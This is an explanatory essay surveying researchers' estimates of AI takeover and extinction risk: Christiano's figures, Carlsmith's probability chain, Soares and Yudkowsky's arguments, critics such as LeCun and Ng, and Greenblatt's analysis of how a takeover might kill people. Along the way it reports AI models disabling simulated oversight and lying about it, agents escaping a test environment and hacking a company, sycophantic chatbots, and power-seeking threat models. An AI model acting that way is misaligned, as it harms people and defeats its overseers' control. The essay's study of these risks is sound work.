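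Christiano has given more figures than anyone else on the list, and they vary widely. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true risk is lower, because governments may step in.

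A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down. In the interview, published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. These figures fit together. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. A third multiplied by a half is about 17%, which is a reasonable reading of "significantly more than 10%". (The multiplication is only an illustration, as Christiano did not present his estimate this way.)

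*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at the lectures Christiano saw a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop his listeners from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. This is twice his takeover figure for the same period, but it also includes harm from failed takeovers, such as one that crippled the power grid.

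Christiano's one-year estimate in September was 4%, and ten weeks later he said the risk was "more like 10% than 1%". The later statement describes an order of magnitude, so it doesn't show that his estimate rose to 10%. On a scale where each step multiplies the risk by the same amount, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, so 4% was already more like 10% than 1%. Constantin's report on the interview, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), describes new evidence that Christiano cited, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. His 20% remark does suggest that he became more worried, but it is unclear by how much, and in September he had said that his numbers were not precise or stable estimates.

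Journalists have also changed Christiano's time horizons. Wilkins applies the coin flip to "the next year or so", though the words Wilkins quotes include no time period, while Wells reports three years. Three years fits Christiano's other figures better, since a 50% risk for a single year would be hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives in that year.

### People who expect some of humanity to survive

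In the lecture that Wells describes, Christiano used "takeover" to mean a situation where AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", as humans do on Earth today, and where a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense need not kill anyone, but he considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change of power, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. He would call the result terrible "even if we don't die", because humanity would no longer decide its own future.

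A sizeable group of safety researchers consider a takeover quite likely and the death of everyone less likely, and they think a takeover would be bad enough even without extinction. Shlegeris's headline figure is for takeover, and Wolfe's worry about many bad paths doesn't depend on extinction either. These researchers can sound relaxed or sound like Yudkowsky, depending on whether an interviewer asks only about extinction or about "doom".

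Their warnings are easy to misread in both directions. Christiano told the Toronto audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", which Gibbs (2026) turned into the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Wells went further and wrote that AI "will probably kill most of us". That doesn't follow from Christiano's remark, because the most likely cause of death can have a probability well under 50%. Cancer, Canada's leading cause of death, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths there. If someone had a 20% chance of being killed by AI, and cancer accounted for a quarter of the remaining 80%, their chance of dying of cancer would also be 20%. Any figure above about 20% would therefore make AI the most likely cause. Christiano's claim is alarming, but it is compatible with most of the audience dying of something else.

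Yudkowsky was among the first to warn about superintelligence. He and Soares state their position in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because their prediction is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, they can be very confident in it and still hope that everyone lives. They do not claim certainty. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book, they reject Hinton's description of Yudkowsky as "99.999" percent confident and call that degree of confidence insane.

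Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike p(doom) as a measure because, in their view, a single number doesn't show whether the speaker thinks people can't prevent the disaster or thinks they can but won't. Suppose two researchers both say 80%. The first believes that a treaty banning superintelligence would reduce the risk to 75%, and the second believes it would reduce the risk to 5%. Only the second has much reason to campaign for a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that listeners who assume everyone with a high number agrees with the first researcher will give up trying to stop a preventable disaster. They would prefer a separate probability for each response that society might choose. Christiano comes close to this by giving one estimate for full-speed AI development and another for what he actually expects.

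### People who reject the concern

LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, thinks any p(doom) is a wild guess, but he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Ng, a computer scientist known for his online machine learning courses, wrote in a June 2023 letter to readers that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction (Ng 2023, *Existential Risk?*). He was open to being wrong because he respected some of those who disagreed, and he planned to interview several of them.

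Ng did see other dangers, and listed bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentration of power. Many people who fear lock-in also worry about concentration of power, but they have a larger harm in mind. They fear that a power grab could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe. Ng mentions concentration of power alongside bias, as a problem for a technology whose overall effect he expects to be a "massive contribution to society".

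The disagreement with Christiano is different. For AI to cause extinction, it must become powerful enough to take over, some system must try and succeed, and everyone must then die. Christiano is unsure about the last step, while LeCun and Ng see little risk of getting that far. A very low estimate for extinction can therefore come from someone who is not worried about AI or from someone who expects a takeover with survivors.

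Another researcher has publicly said that Achiam, who works at OpenAI, puts the chance of misaligned AI killing all humans by 2032 at about one in a million. This figure is second-hand, so it may not be exactly what he believes. The same researcher asked why it was so low. Perhaps Achiam doubts that AI will match top human experts by then, or thinks a takeover would need even more powerful systems that will come later. He might also expect misalignment to be too mild to cause a takeover, or expect people to survive one. If either of the first two reasons is right, he could still be very worried about 2040. Without his own answer, it would be a mistake to group him with LeCun.

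In his letter, Ng also makes two broader arguments against the concern. First, he cites the computer scientist Chris Manning, who described a large, quiet majority of AI researchers who do not share the fears of the "loud" safety community. This is partly right, since few researchers name extinction as their main worry, but most respondents to the AI Impacts survey four months later did not dismiss the risk. Second, Ng argues that new technologies have often caused panics, including fears that elevators would give people brain fever. Past false alarms are a reason for suspicion, but as Ng says, this alarm is unusual because prominent scientists in the field share it.

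The best-known critic outside research is Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Axios reports that many people saw it either as a blunder or as "a calculated dose of fear marketing". The suspicion of marketing is understandable, because a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors may want to own part of the company that makes it.

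Coxon had already denied that this was a marketing stunt, writing that executives tone down their language in the press and sound more afraid in private. Drake Thomas of Anthropic told a skeptic that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. Zeteo asked whether he would still feel that way after the share sale.

Warnings are more persuasive when they come from people who have given something up, as Coxon did by leaving the industry. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, supported him and wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Researchers also had these fears before there were chatbots to sell. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked how likely human-level AI was to have very bad consequences, including extinction, and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". It is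 hard to believe that all of these people are lying to raise Anthropic's share price.

But sincere warnings can also be good for business. Reuters reported before the sale that Anthropic planned to tell investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares must disclose their risks, so the warning is weak evidence of either honesty or salesmanship. The warning did not deter buyers. In Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky compares the sale to the last plane out of Saigon, with people rushing to make money from AI before something bad happens.

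A better objection is that the companies do not act as though they believe the warnings. Amodei published an essay in September urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. Both companies released new models that month, though OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, described their version of slowing down as "don't speed up a lot". Wilkins similarly asks why anyone with Christiano's views would sit on the board of an AI company. Christiano answers that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but to have drawn opposite conclusions about where to work. Staying at a company is poor evidence that someone's fears are fake, but it can be evidence that money, competition or hope motivates them more than fear does.

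Some critics argue that talk of doom takes attention away from other problems, an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Ng cites the linguist Emily Bender, who considers such talk a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Ng adds that regulators who spend time on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself have less time for privacy and antitrust law. This objection could be right even if the risk of extinction is real. People who play down the risk can have motives too. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need and would lose a lot of money in a slowdown, but that doesn't make him wrong.

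### Hinton on guessing

Hinton has called such probability estimates a gut feeling, and he told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess". When Huang complained that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science", Hinton replied in the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

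Hinton and LeCun therefore agree that the numbers are guesses, but Hinton takes the uncertainty as a reason for alarm and LeCun does not. On *Newsnight*, Hinton said that it would be silly to put the risk at just 1%, because humanity has never dealt with anything that may soon be more intelligent than itself. This conflicts somewhat with his view that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, since ruling out 1% is itself a kind of estimate. The most charitable reading is that nobody knows enough to justify a very low figure. The same reasoning counts against a very high one. It doesn't show whether 5% or 30% is closer to the truth, but the difference hardly matters for the decision about the bus.

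## Why researchers disagree about losing control of AI

AI systems could permanently escape human control only if they had the ability to do so and some tendency to use it, and if people deployed them where they had the opportunity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) organise the evidence around these three conditions in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They report that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

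### The case for near-certain disaster

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whoever builds superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it. Their colleagues, the research scientists at MIRI, agree, and in *The Problem* (2024) they expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. The book's argument rests on three premises.

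One reason researchers worry about losing control of AI is that training does not give developers precise control over an AI's goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well, rather than writing its goals into code, and many different motives could produce the same good behaviour. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes an example from the book's online supplement about an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, or instead about bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. During training, all of these motives lead to a red barn. A much more capable AI could find other ways to get bright colours or approval, and its owner might not like them.

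Evolution is the authors' main precedent. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, which gave people a taste for things like sex, but people later invented contraception. This shows that a selection process can produce minds with goals other than the one it selected for. It is weaker evidence about how far an AI's goals would stray, because developers can watch for the problem and change the training. Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, noting that the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees is limited because chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced us.

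Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that almost any goal an AI might have would conflict with human interests. Energy, computing power and safety from being switched off are useful for nearly every purpose, and humans use the same resources and could switch the AI off. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but each has a reason to want control of all the resources in the universe, so they may still become rivals.

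This reasoning works best for an AI whose goal is to get as much of something as possible. Someone who only wants a driving licence has no reason to take over the country, and being cleverer would only help them pass the test sooner. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a wide range of goals lead to power-seeking. The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to such proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Researchers don't yet know how often training would produce unlimited goals rather than modest ones.

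Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets no second try. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a superintelligence that took control would not let anyone correct the mistake. Developers can practise on systems too weak to take over, but methods that work on those may fail on the first system that is strong enough.

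The argument needs all three premises. If developers get many tries, imprecise control over goals is an ordinary engineering problem, and if most goals are harmless, a single failed try might not matter much. Harms adds that nobody should become as pessimistic as the authors after reading one short book, because their confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any. That experience may explain their confidence, but it is hard for an outsider to check.

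### Whether AI needs to want anything

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers describes coming to the subject late. He had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, announced that he was leaving mathematical research right after winning a Fields Medal. Gowers had long worried more about climate change, and he says he is still too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk.

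He thinks of the debate as a stack of layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people first think of, the next contains the standard replies, and the layers above contain replies to those replies. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He suspects this was because he offered little beyond the bottom layer. He mainly argued then that an AI would need wants to want to kill us, and that it isn't clear AI has any.

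The usual reply is that AI could be dangerous without feeling anything. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it will still trap an opponent's queen. Carlsmith therefore defines the systems that worry him by what they do. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world that includes the effects of gaining power. Bengio and colleagues also define the relevant abilities by observable behaviour, without assuming anything about consciousness.

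A chess program pursues its objective only on the board, and a chatbot that answers a question and stops may have no lasting objective. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". But companies are trying to build agents that keep working towards a goal for a long time and get around obstacles, because customers will pay for them. Researchers then disagree about whether such an agent would pursue only the job it was given or would also try to stop people from interfering with it. That question is much harder to dismiss than whether AI wants anything, and it has little to do with consciousness.

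### Reasons for optimism

Optimists point to how today's models learn. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before its developers train it to be helpful, so by then it already has concepts such as kindness, cheating and consent. In older arguments about AI, a programmer often writes out a list of human values and forgets something vital. A system that learns from examples is less likely to make that kind of mistake, just as an image generator rarely draws a face without a nose.

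Developers then use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book and received a long reply from Harms, thinks there is a 70% chance that this sort of training is enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment. The blogger's evidence was that existing models are "nice and friendly".

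Harms disagrees, citing chatbots that threatened or flattered their users. He argues that human ratings reward an AI for telling people what they want to hear, so if slaveholders had trained one this way, it would have learned to defend slavery. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this worry, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but not at giving correct answers. An AI can also understand human values without acting on them. Bentham's Bulldog conceded to Harms that earlier models were harmless more because they didn't act as agents than because they were nice. This weakens the evidence from those models a lot, since the danger comes from agents.

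A second hope is that failures will appear early, while people can still fix them. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents, perhaps AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, before a very large one. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. He points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have avoided human cloning. But he also says this might not work, because capabilities could improve too fast for anyone to learn from the incidents, competitors might be unwilling to pay for safer methods, and a misaligned system might behave well for years since rebelling early would be a bad strategy.

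AI could also help to align AI. Researchers are already developing ways for some AI systems to supervise others, and systems that can do research could work on safety much faster than people can. This would be a great advantage if the systems were trustworthy, but if they weren't, researchers would have to check work that they might not understand. Systems that speed up safety research would probably speed up the development of more powerful AI as well, so it matters which they would speed up more.

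In their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. To do without us, it would need fully automated mines, factories, power plants and shipping, and each step towards these would give people a chance to intervene. This is a better argument against AI killing everyone soon than against AI taking power, because an AI could rule people while still needing their work. Carlsmith notes that it could pay, persuade or threaten them into working for it.

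### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the argument from friction most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan had already made a similar argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), where he and his coauthors wrote that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it.

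Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity, when factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they benefited much from electric motors. They also think an AI's abilities matter less than the power people give it. An AI would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and companies could limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cutoffs. They therefore think people could control an AI even if it weren't perfectly aligned.

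The economic part of this forecast has held up fairly well. According to Bengio and colleagues, national studies in Denmark and the United States found no overall effect of AI on employment, though several other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. AI use ranged from over half of working-age adults in Singapore to under a tenth of people in many poorer countries. But the number of users has grown faster than it did for personal computers or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such counts can mislead, because they include people who try a chatbot once a week without reorganising their jobs around it.

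Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about AI's abilities and about controlling access look weaker. They doubted that AI would greatly outperform human experts across mental work in general. That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month this autumn, although mathematics may be a special case because a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt harms nobody. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, using access that nobody had decided to give them. Better permissions might have prevented this, so the incident does not refute their recommendations, but it does show that AI can gain power that nobody chose to give it.

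Slow adoption also offers limited protection against an AI still inside the company that made it. Hospitals and law firms may take twenty years to adopt a technology that its developer uses every day for research on the next model.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy breaks the risk into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. It gives each step a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

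| Step | Probability | Main reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Specialised tools may do the work instead |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the danger |
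| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier incidents may prompt people to act |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People may regain control |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AIs might create a good future |

Multiplying the steps gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The result is not an estimate of extinction, since the chain ends with people losing power, whether or not they survive. It also leaves out people misusing AI that obeys them.

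If the technology is certain to arrive by 2070, the first number becomes 1 and the total rises to about 8%. Companies already compete to sell AI agents, so one could also set the incentives step to 1, which gives about 10%. But the other numbers should probably change too. Carlsmith was partly reassured that researchers might have fifty years to work on alignment, and they will have less time if powerful AI arrives much sooner.

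In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the individual steps. He never claimed much precision. He got totals from about 0.1% to about 40% when he used the lowest and highest values he found reasonable for each step, and he said his main estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Whether long chains make the risk look small

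Bentham's Bulldog used the same kind of chain in the review and reached 2.6%. The blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents and a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them if somebody does. If it doesn't, there is a 70% chance that better methods will. If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and otherwise a 20% chance that AI can't defeat humanity anyway. For a catastrophe to happen, all five protections must fail:

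0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026

The blogger's 2.6% estimate is about half of Carlsmith's original figure, even though it has no end date. Like his, it covers disempowerment as well as death. The blogger still considers this outrageously high, and gives a further 8% to catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

Soares thinks 5% is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives his own numbers for a shorter chain from Carlsmith's appendix.

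| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| The technology becomes feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith and Soares differ only slightly about when the technology will arrive. Their disagreement about alignment almost triples Soares's total relative to Carlsmith's, and their disagreement about whether unsafe systems would win multiplies it by nearly five again. Carlsmith can imagine AI doing enormous damage before people stop it, but Soares thinks the first system that could design something like deadly nanomachines could kill everyone before anyone could respond.

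Soares says even 77% seems too low, partly because of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each one produced an overall chance of about 2%, but he won the nomination. A candidate who clears the first three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%.

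Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of making the same mistake. If ordinary training fails to align AI, alignment is probably harder than people thought, and better methods are more likely to fail too. To illustrate, if we raise their chance of failure from 30% to 60%, and the chance that people fail to shut the systems down from 40% to 70%, the blogger's 2.6% becomes about 9%. Harms also objects that a chain of steps ignores other routes to the same disaster, and that people tend to give each step a middling probability, so adding steps makes almost anything look unlikely.

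Bentham's Bulldog replies that each number already applies only to cases where the earlier protections have failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things must go wrong. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. But in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubts that the missing routes account for more than half of the risk. A forecaster in the same discussion says that breaking questions into steps often improves predictions about world politics, where people are too quick to assume that a quarrel will become a war.

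Chains can also exaggerate danger. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Multiplying the years together gives a 63% chance of disaster, even though the number for each year sounds optimistic. Each number therefore has to be chosen carefully in light of the earlier ones. The objection to long chains is a good reason to distrust 2.6% as a precise figure, but it can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, who used the same three steps and got answers that differ by a factor of fifteen. As Carlsmith says, they mostly disagree about the steps themselves.

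### What the 2026 evidence shows

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Researchers had seen early signs of the necessary abilities in laboratories, where some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and a real loss of control would require them to combine many abilities over a long period. The evidence that agents could not yet work on their own for long came from 2025, and it has become dated quickly because the length of the tasks they could manage had been doubling about every seven months.

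In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. They defined loss of control more broadly than takeover, to include any case where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Many of the studies used artificial situations, and it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern from its training. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would carry over to real use.

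Both sides can find support in this. The team probably reviewed too many striking results, since those attract the most attention, yet the evidence was still weak. But the studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, and a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be too risky to run. People who wait for strong evidence before worrying may therefore not get it in time.

The two reviews also differ on whether models know when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned slightly against this. The study with the soundest methods found evidence against it, and the two studies that supported it couldn't separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise tests. If they are right, a model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or may only have noticed that it was being tested.

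## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if every safeguard fails and misaligned AI systems take over, everyone's death is "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival ("So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

Greenblatt finds that level of confidence implausible. In notes for Redwood Research, he estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. Averaged over the outcomes he considers, about half the people alive at the time would die. He calls the notes low-effort and doubts that the exact figure should change many decisions, but he gives the numbers behind it, so readers can see what his relative optimism depends on.

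### Three ways people could die

An AI might kill people to win power or keep it. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most of humanity this way or almost nobody, depending partly on how strong the AI is. An AI far stronger than its opponents could ignore them, but one that could only just win might have to kill anybody able to fight back. Many rogue AIs would also be more dangerous than one, since mass death only has to be useful to one of them.

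Killing people could also hurt the AI's chances if it still needs human allies or wants to avoid provoking a stronger response. Greenblatt was partly persuaded by human coups, which usually kill only a small share of the population. Some commenters on the Redwood Research notes object that a general who seizes a country wants people to rule over, while an AI with enough robots would not. That is a good reason to expect an AI to care less about casualties, but it doesn't show that the AI would need to kill many people to take over. In 1940, for example, the Dutch army surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million.

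Industrial growth could kill people as a side effect, even if they posed no threat to the AI. An AI that wanted resources might build factories and power plants until their heat boiled the oceans, or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if the AI had all the power and no reason to spare anyone.

Finally, an AI could actively want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that Greenblatt would count them as dead. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a misaligned system might end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is fairly unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than what happens to the people alive today.

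### Why sparing people would be cheap

Much of Greenblatt's optimism comes from how little a superintelligence would lose by keeping people alive. The loss would come mainly from delay, because the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach before the AI could spread to them. Greenblatt estimates that moving people into shelters before Earth became uninhabitable would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce the loss to as little as a trillionth. Leaving Earth undamaged would mean a larger loss than building shelters, but probably still less than a billionth.

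The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same argument using the solar system alone. Our whole civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and the human species could survive on far less. So humanity would survive if even a tiny fraction of AIs cared very slightly about keeping some people around. They might do so out of concern or nostalgia, to keep a promise to humans who had helped them, or because they wanted to experiment on people. MacAskill thinks that if humanity is disempowered, it has over a 50% chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80% or more. His figure isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's, because it also covers futures in which people lose control gradually and feel fine about it.

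In a reply to Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many different goals, from preserving the environment to treating fictional characters well. He still saw about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths.

An AI might spare people because of its own preferences or because of trade. It might one day meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each can predict how the other reasons. A civilisation elsewhere that had kept control of its own AIs might devote some resources to the goals of any AI that spares its makers. An AI that worked this out could keep people alive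 in return. Soares says one version of this idea has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him, but Greenblatt's estimate relies heavily on trade.

A slight motive to spare people might not be enough. An impatient AI could care a lot about a month's delay to protect them, and an AI might never get round to such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations. If several AIs were racing for resources, one that paused to protect people could lose much of its share to the others. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage before a long contest over resources could develop.

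### How the estimate adds up

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs in power have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough. The chance that the motive exists and protects people from industrial expansion is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. This lowers the 20% to about 15%, and the result rises to 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly. Allowing for that, he arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

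| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, or about 25%. (Strictly, nobody can die twice, and treating the causes as independent gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%.) In the 75% of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the average toll is

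0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or about half of humanity.

The most important number is the 15% for extinction through expansion. Greenblatt doesn't explain it, but it equals his chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone, in which case he thinks everyone would die. If that is where it comes from, his result depends heavily on the 85% chance that they do have such a motive. Lowering that to 50% raises the total chance of extinction from 22% to 54%, using the stricter formula. Doubling the figure for an active wish to kill raises the total only to 26%, and doubling the one for the takeover itself raises it to 27%.

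In later comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimated the two motives separately. He put the chance that AIs care enough by themselves at 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at 75%, provided they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But he accepts that they are linked, since both are more likely if concern for weaker beings is common among intelligent minds, and this would make the combined chance somewhat lower.

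Someone who rejects the trade argument but accepts everything else is left with 35%, and their estimate of the chance of extinction rises to about 68%. A reader's opinion of trade with distant aliens can therefore affect the answer more than their opinion of how violent a takeover would be. Greenblatt had become a little more pessimistic by then. He put the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%, though his figure for extinction was still about 25%.

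### Whether an AI would care even slightly

*But why would the AI kill us?* is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could burn the biosphere for fuel and could surround the sun with solar collectors, leaving Earth to freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans who weren't in its way, because people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars arrived, and those that remain are kept by people who enjoy having them around. One commenter replies that an AI could prevent a rival more gently, since assigning several superintelligent police officers to every human would still take almost none of its resources.

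In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes a claim popular among some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because space is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. People also couldn't count on trading their labor for sunlight, because a superintelligence could probably produce more with the same energy.

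This refutes the claim that an AI would keep humans alive just because doing so would take few resources, but Greenblatt doesn't make that claim. Yudkowsky also accepts that an AI that wanted people alive could support everyone on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He and Greenblatt disagree about whether an AI would want people alive. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

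By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a series of accidents in our history that an AI would not share, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to understand others. Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness in AI more likely. If many different things can each make a mind a little kinder, AI training may well include some of them, especially since AI systems learn from human writing and developers reward them for appearing kind. Neither side has much evidence, because humans are the only minds of this sort anyone has observed. The human example is also hard to interpret, since people protect some weaker species and have wiped out others without much thought.

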